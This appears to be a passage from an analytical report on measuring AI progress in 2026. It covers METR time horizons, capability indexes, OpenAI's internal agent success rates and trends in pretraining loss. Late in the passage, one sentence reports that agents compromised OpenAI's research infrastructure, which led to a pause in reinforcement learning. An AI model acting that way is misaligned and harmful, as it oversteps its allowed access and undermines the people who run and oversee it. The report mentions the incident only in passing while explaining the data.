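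If the model instead succeeded about half the time on both 40-hour and 160-hour tasks, the suite would have a second flat stretch, like the one between 2 and 30 minutes. A slightly better model could then appear to have a time horizon two doublings longer.

### Does 3.6 months show acceleration?

Press accounts compared the new figure with the four-month doubling time they associated with the original graph. METR's original headline figure was seven months, for models since 2019, and the four-month rate described only the later models. Doubling times are comparable only when they start from the same year. Faisal gives no start date for the 3.6 months, so the table compares it with each fit METR published for TH1.1 in January.

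| Start of the fit | Doubling time in January | Doublings per year at 3.6 months, compared with January |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 6.5 months | 81% more |
| 2023 | 4.3 months | 19% more |
| 2024 | 2.9 months | 19% fewer |

The same 3.6-month doubling time would therefore be a modest acceleration if the new fit starts in 2023 and a modest slowdown if it starts in 2024. The January doubling times were slightly too short because of the curve-fitting mistake that METR corrected in March. Correcting them would make the acceleration larger and the slowdown smaller. Neither difference is large enough to show that the pace has changed.

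A fit over several years would also register a recent acceleration only weakly. Suppose the models are evenly spaced in time and progress becomes r times as fast partway through the period:

fitted slope = old slope × [1 + (r − 1) × u²(3 − 2u)]

Here u is the share of the fitted period that comes after the change. If horizons double every four months for the first 29 months of a three-year fit and every two months for the last seven, u is 7/36 and the fitted doubling time is still about 3.6 months.

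The same formula allows a check against METR's study of Anthropic, which found that index scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 for Anthropic's models, and 1.4 times as fast across all developers. If the frontier horizon had started growing 1.4 times as fast that October, a three-year fit would again give a doubling time of about 3.6 months. If it had started growing 1.9 times as fast, the fit would give about 3.2 months.

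A steady trend, a moderate acceleration a year ago and a sharp one in the spring would all produce the published number. But over the next six months, the frontier horizon would grow about threefold on the steady trend, fourfold after the moderate acceleration and eightfold after the sharp one.

The update's result is good evidence that fast growth continued through the months when METR had no reliable measurements, but weak evidence about whether it sped up further. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, a 3.6-month doubling time gives a horizon of about 30 hours at the start of July and 74 hours on the day of the update. GPT-6 Astra came after GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR tested in June, so its horizon of about a week is within a factor of two of that trend no matter when in the second half of the year it appeared. A factor of two is about the usual width of METR's error bars for a single model.

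### The METR Capability Index

Kinniment and colleagues also introduced the METR Capability Index (MCI), METR's own combined score. A combined score is useful once timing people becomes too expensive, because researchers can use it to compare models on tasks that no person has finished.

METR's time horizon formula shows how such a comparison can work. Suppose two models attempt the same set of very long tasks, and the first succeeds 20% of the time and the second 60%. Their odds of success are 1 to 4 and 3 to 2, so the second model's odds are six times as high. With a β of 0.6, each doubling of the horizon multiplies the odds by about 1.5, so a sixfold difference corresponds to about 4.3 doublings. Because the calculation uses no human times for those tasks, it can't show whether the second model has gone from 1 hour to 20 or from 10 hours to 200.

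Giving up hours as the unit is reasonable for monitoring acceleration, since only the rate of change matters. But the slope of such an index depends on assumptions about how hard the tasks are relative to one another, as the AECI's did, and the index saturates if the models solve every task. In the example above, if the second model solved every task, its odds would be infinite and the gap between the two models would have no upper limit.

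### Two tests of judgment

All the horizons METR had published came from tasks with answers a program can check, which suit reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply when nobody can say exactly what counts as success, or when the result takes a long time to become clear, as in deciding which research question to pursue next. According to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review considered the central question to be how far progress on checkable tasks carries over to such work.

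The answer matters for a takeoff because the work that AI can't do limits the overall speed. Suppose AI did all the checkable parts of research instantly, while people did the judgment-heavy rest at their old pace. If the rest made up a quarter of the original labour, research labour would become four times as productive, and if it made up a ninth, nine times. In Cotra's simple model, research labour has to become four to nine times as productive to double the overall rate of progress. Judgment-heavy work could therefore make up no more than about 11% to 25% of research labour, unless AI helped with that too.

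METR included two tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations that METR might use in its own research, and METR's staff scored the designs. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than the people METR compared them with.

Accounts of the evaluation-design results differ in tone. Newsroom America reports that METR employees considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and Faisal reports that none was good enough for METR to use. METR itself rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar".

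The press accounts and METR's wording could both be true if a design could meet the bar without being adopted. A competent design may still not be worth the staff time to run, because METR also needs that time for its own ideas. The press accounts are the better guide to what the models could contribute in November, which was very little. To judge how much the models have changed, METR's wording is more useful because it compares models a year apart.

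A finding that no design was useful also needs a human comparison, like the one METR used when maintainers reviewed code. METR would need to know how often its staff would adopt a competent colleague's idea. If they would adopt one in ten, a model exactly as good as that colleague would have no successes in 20 designs about 12% of the time, and none in 50 designs about 0.5% of the time.

The scores also come from people judging proposals for their own organisation. They know best what METR needs, but another evaluator might apply a different standard, and a model could score higher by learning METR's preferences without getting better at research.

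These results are not yet enough to establish a trend. Ratings such as "clearly below" and "borderline above" are ranked, but the distances between them are undefined, so they can't be used to calculate a doubling time. There are also few judgment tasks, so a change in one could change the overall result. Matt Putz, one of the researchers behind the update, told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify", and expects trends on them to remain difficult to establish.

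Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and incoming professor at the University of California, Berkeley, welcomed the move towards more creative evaluations. Kapoor was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, and thought a fuller understanding would take much more work.

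## Measures that disagree with the series, late 2026

For its November update, METR tested public models on tasks it had chosen. In the same weeks, companies published their own data on how often agents finish company researchers' everyday work and how well new models predict text. The data on everyday work suggest that METR's time horizons greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that agents can complete, and the text-prediction data suggest that progress at OpenAI has accelerated since February far more than any benchmark shows.

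### Horizons on researchers' own work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a September 2026 post, explains how the company calculates success rates from its researchers' day-to-day use of coding agents. OpenAI groups the tasks by the estimated time a person would need, and an AI classifier judges whether the agent succeeded. Sessions with unclear outcomes are excluded.

A second post in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), updated the results. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the share of tasks that agents completed without anyone stepping in:

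| Human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Applying METR's formula to these success rates gives approximate horizons if every task is placed at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale, at 2.8 or 5.7 hours. The 50% horizon rises from 51 minutes in March to about 2 hours 13 minutes in October, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. These figures are just a rough guide, because each curve is fitted to two success rates and the 80% horizons are well below the shortest tasks in the table. Even so, METR's estimate for GPT-6 Astra, about 40 hours, is roughly 18 times the October 50% horizon.

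Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs a finished model. In September, OpenAI had announced an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. That claim allows for human direction, which agents often needed. Over half of the successful 4-to-8-hour tasks in the preceding six months had involved at least one intervention.

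The improvement since March may not all come from better models. The mix of tasks changed over the period, as The Rundown AI notes, and researchers may have learned which jobs to delegate. They may also have started handing over harder jobs, which would hide some of the models' improvement.

### Naam's 33-fold gap

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that 80% horizons on internal work at OpenAI and Google refute the forecasts people build on METR's graph. He compares them with the horizons the models should have on METR's scale, which he infers from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The Google data come from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, the document in which Google describes the model and its tests.

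Matched model by model, the inferred horizons are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Naam also estimates that the best model available on 1 September had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. The OpenAI figure is close to the 16 minutes that the published success rates imply.

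Naam further claims that the gap is widening, which matters more for a takeoff. From June to October, OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's trend would predict. Naam also finds gaps of 111-fold and 114-fold against the AI 2027 scenario. The AI Futures Project has since said it drew the scenario's public curve too high, so those ratios are weak evidence about METR's series.

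In an addendum, Naam responds to the objections that the ECI may be the wrong measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead, and that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible.

The ECI objection casts some doubt on the larger ratios. METR's corrected 80% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, was about 1 hour 10 minutes. To reach 26.7 hours by September, the frontier would have had to double every month and a half. At the rate METR reported in November, one doubling every 3.6 months, it would have reached about 4.4 hours. The conversion from ECI therefore makes the frontier gap about six times larger than METR's trend would, but 4.4 hours is still 22 times OpenAI's 12 minutes.

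Anthropic's lead can't explain much of the remaining gap. The 33-fold figure already compares OpenAI's agents with the horizons inferred for OpenAI's own models. If Anthropic's agents matched METR's horizons on real research work while OpenAI's had horizons 33 times shorter, Anthropic would be five doublings ahead, or about 18 months at METR's November rate. Anthropic's benchmark scores don't show a lead that large.

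Anthropic has published a different measure, the share of its research and development led by Claude, which rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt under supervision, and Claude supplied some of the ratings, so the figure can't be converted into a time horizon. Naam thinks a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress is irresponsible to withhold better data, and urges the companies to compete on openness.

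Impossible tasks could explain much of the disagreement about 80% horizons. People completed most of METR's original tasks, so those were possible, but a researcher may ask an agent to fix a fault that lies in someone else's system or to make an unworkable idea work. If 15% of tasks at every length are impossible, an agent must succeed on 94% of the possible ones to succeed on 80% overall, which means odds of 16 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. With a β of 0.6, that makes the 80% horizon ten times shorter, while the 50% horizon shrinks by less than half. If more than a fifth of the tasks were impossible, no agent could have an 80% horizon.

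Whose time is being estimated probably matters as much. METR rates tasks by how long they take a skilled newcomer, and in its own small test newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates refer to a researcher who knows the code, a task it rates at 12 minutes could take a newcomer 1 to 3.6 hours. That difference alone would cut the 33-fold gap to roughly 2-fold to 7-fold.

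These explanations account for the size of the gap but not its growth, since a constant share of impossible tasks, or a constant advantage for insiders, would leave both trends equally steep. At METR's November rate, horizons double 3.3 times a year. The internal 50% horizon, estimated from OpenAI's success rates, doubled at a rate of 2.4 times a year. If both rates held, the ratio between the two would roughly double every year, and the ratio between the 80% horizons would grow more than sixfold. The change in what researchers delegate could account for some of this, and the record covers only seven months.

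Naam's case is therefore stronger against extrapolation than against METR's measurements. A forecaster who takes a 40-hour horizon to mean that agents can do a week of a researcher's work unsupervised will be badly wrong about 2026. Judging whether agents are improving more slowly on real work than on METR's tasks depends on the 80% figures, which are the easiest to distort.

### Pretraining loss

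The other kind of company data comes from the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the measure with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words, and the researchers look up the probability it gave to "chocolate". They repeat this for every token in a body of text that the model did not train on:

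loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

Each p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and N is the number of tokens. A lower loss means better predictions. OpenAI calls this loss log-perplexity.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's figures on 22 November. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most AI techniques harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data, so progress in prediction is what to track. He proposed that companies agree on limits to the loss and not cross each one until they are better able to understand and monitor their models. The losses in the table are from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column gives e^(−loss), the typical (geometric mean) probability the model assigned to the right token.

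| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing major mathematical results | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% |

Two days later, METR analysed OpenAI's measurements of 13 models' loss on a fixed set of text from OpenAI's own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines joined at a break. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. The ratio ranged from about four to ten depending on how METR fitted the trend. Going from a loss of 0.76 to OpenAI's next range would take about five or six months at the new rate and around three years at the old one.

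### How much of the break is real

The sevenfold figure is so high largely because the old trend was so slow. GPT-4's loss was 0.08 below GPT-3.5's, a drop that would take more than three and a half years at the old trend's pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and that improvement resumed with GPT-5.3. From GPT-4 to the model at 0.76, the loss fell by about 0.04 a year on average, a quarter of the recent rate.

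That pattern suggests an explanation that involves no help from AI. gw (2026) writes in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research producing results at once. On gw's account, the company fixed its pretraining problems, applied the improvements it had been saving up, and then used computing power it already had for a few larger runs. gw treats this as the default explanation and faults METR's post for leaving it out. If gw is right, the loss should go back to falling more slowly once the saved-up improvements are used up.

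AI seems to have contributed ideas late in the period. OpenAI's interviewees credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said Codex helped generate key pretraining insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. Agents may have sped up coding and experiments earlier, but the break in February came before anyone credited them with ideas.

The measurement is open to question. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If a new tokenizer produces 10% fewer tokens and the model predicts the whole text equally well, the loss per token rises by 11%, for example from 0.91 to 1.01. If OpenAI did not correct for this, the change could have hidden progress in 2024 and made the later break look sharper. OpenAI also acknowledges that its test set is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact, though Mowshowitz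 doubts it.

A change in the training data could also lower the loss without making the model better in general. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with combinations of the public data and public training methods from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data accounted for a 12-fold gain in efficiency and better methods for a 3.7-fold gain. Patel and Han scored the models on benchmarks because loss on one fixed text isn't a fair comparison between models trained on different data. OpenAI's test text is its own code, so a model trained on more code would probably do better on it whatever else it had learned.

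Anthropic's data help somewhat to separate these possibilities. On 4 December Kaplan replied to Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), from the Swedish news site Techkoll, reports that METR added to its November post that Anthropic's loss also seemed to fall faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was nearly flat. That fits gw's account of a company catching up, though a smaller acceleration at both companies is also possible. The two companies used different texts, so only the shapes of their curves can be compared.

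### An acceleration that the indexes miss

If OpenAI's models really improved that much faster, the benchmarks should show it. The fall of 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 came with a six- to ninefold increase in the time horizon, depending on the task suite. At 0.156 a year, a fall that size takes about six months, so if the same relation still held, horizons would now be doubling every two to two and a half months.

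METR's 3.6-month figure doesn't rule that out, because a fit over several years responds slowly to a recent change. But neither the ECI nor METR's own index, the MCI, shows a break in early 2026.

On 5 December Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR offered a tentative explanation, which Techkoll summarises. Models differ in how well they predict text and in how much they gain from writing more output tokens, for example by reasoning at length before answering. Both indexes let models use as many output tokens as are useful, so improvement in either respect can raise the scores. The balance between the two has changed over time in OpenAI's models. METR published the explanation as a note, a category its *Notes* page describes as rough research updates and speculation.

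Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but o3 scored 149 on the ECI and GPT-4o scored 127. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's ECI scores, as nostalgebraist found, began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, midway through the period when its loss was flat. In 2026 the loss fell, and ECI scores kept rising at the same rate.

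But the two changes cancel only if OpenAI's gains from output tokens slowed at about the time its pretraining improved. That is possible, since the easy gains from reinforcement learning were always going to run out, but the note depends on it and the public data can't confirm it. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in the summer, after agents compromised its research infrastructure, but that pause came months after the break and was too short to explain it.

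Kaplan concluded from Anthropic's data that a limit based on loss would miss much of what makes models capable, because large-scale reinforcement learning had produced big gains on measures such as the ECI and almost no change in loss. Kaplan still values loss in research because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov, 2026) gives an outside estimate of how much progress pretraining loss misses. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same pretraining loss, ECI scores rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95% interval 35% to 75%). The result was much the same whether Ivanov measured the loss on code, web text or other data. By this estimate, about half of progress would continue even if pretraining loss stopped falling. Ivanov isn't sure that the figure applies to the leading companies' closed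 models.

It also makes it harder to explain why OpenAI's index shows no break. If half of OpenAI's progress before 2026 had come from lower pretraining loss, a sevenfold faster fall in loss would have made the index rise about four times as fast. Either pretraining contributed far less than half of OpenAI's progress in those years, as the flat loss implies, or part of the fall since February did not come with a gain in general ability.

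### Which measure would move first

Each of these measures becomes available at a different stage in a model's life and registers a different kind of progress:

| Measure | When a company could have it | What it can register |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | At the end of pretraining | Better data, algorithms and scale in pretraining |
| Capability index (ECI, AECI, MCI) | After reinforcement learning | Both stages, on tasks with checkable answers |
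| Success on internal work | After researchers have used the model | Usefulness in research, including reliability |
| METR time horizon | After METR's tests, usually after release | Both stages, on METR's tasks |

If better pretraining caused an acceleration, pretraining loss would usually show it before METR's time horizon did. Outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months, according to gw, and a company knows the loss before reinforcement learning starts. METR's horizon for the same model might come months later, after reinforcement learning, release and METR's testing. Measuring loss also doesn't require timing people on tasks, and it doesn't depend on a set of tasks that models can outgrow.

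But outsiders can measure loss only for models whose weights they can download. For models from the leading American companies, they have to rely on what those companies choose to publish. OpenAI's data on 13 models and Anthropic's curve came out within two weeks of each other.

If reinforcement learning caused the acceleration, the indexes would show it first and the loss would not show it at all. Not every benchmark would show it, though. When reasoning models arrived, progress sped up on three of the four measures that Epoch AI examined. The exception was WeirdML V2, a machine learning test that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that companies had not aimed their reinforcement learning at such constrained work.

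Success on internal work might rise earlier than any of these measures in a takeoff, because agents have to become useful to researchers before they can speed up the next model. The rise from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks between March and October is consistent with the start of that process, but also with agents only saving researchers some routine work. A short horizon doesn't rule out an early effect either, since OpenAI's staff credited Codex with pretraining insights while the company's agents were still failing most four-to-eight-hour tasks.

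Pachocki thinks that fundamental advances in pretraining could arrive in quick succession as soon as 2027, with AI contributing to them. If AI-generated ideas are behind the faster fall in loss, that faster fall should continue after the two years of saved-up improvements that gw describes run out, and the ECI and MCI should also start to accelerate unless gains from reinforcement learning keep shrinking. If gw is right, the loss curve should flatten again during 2027.
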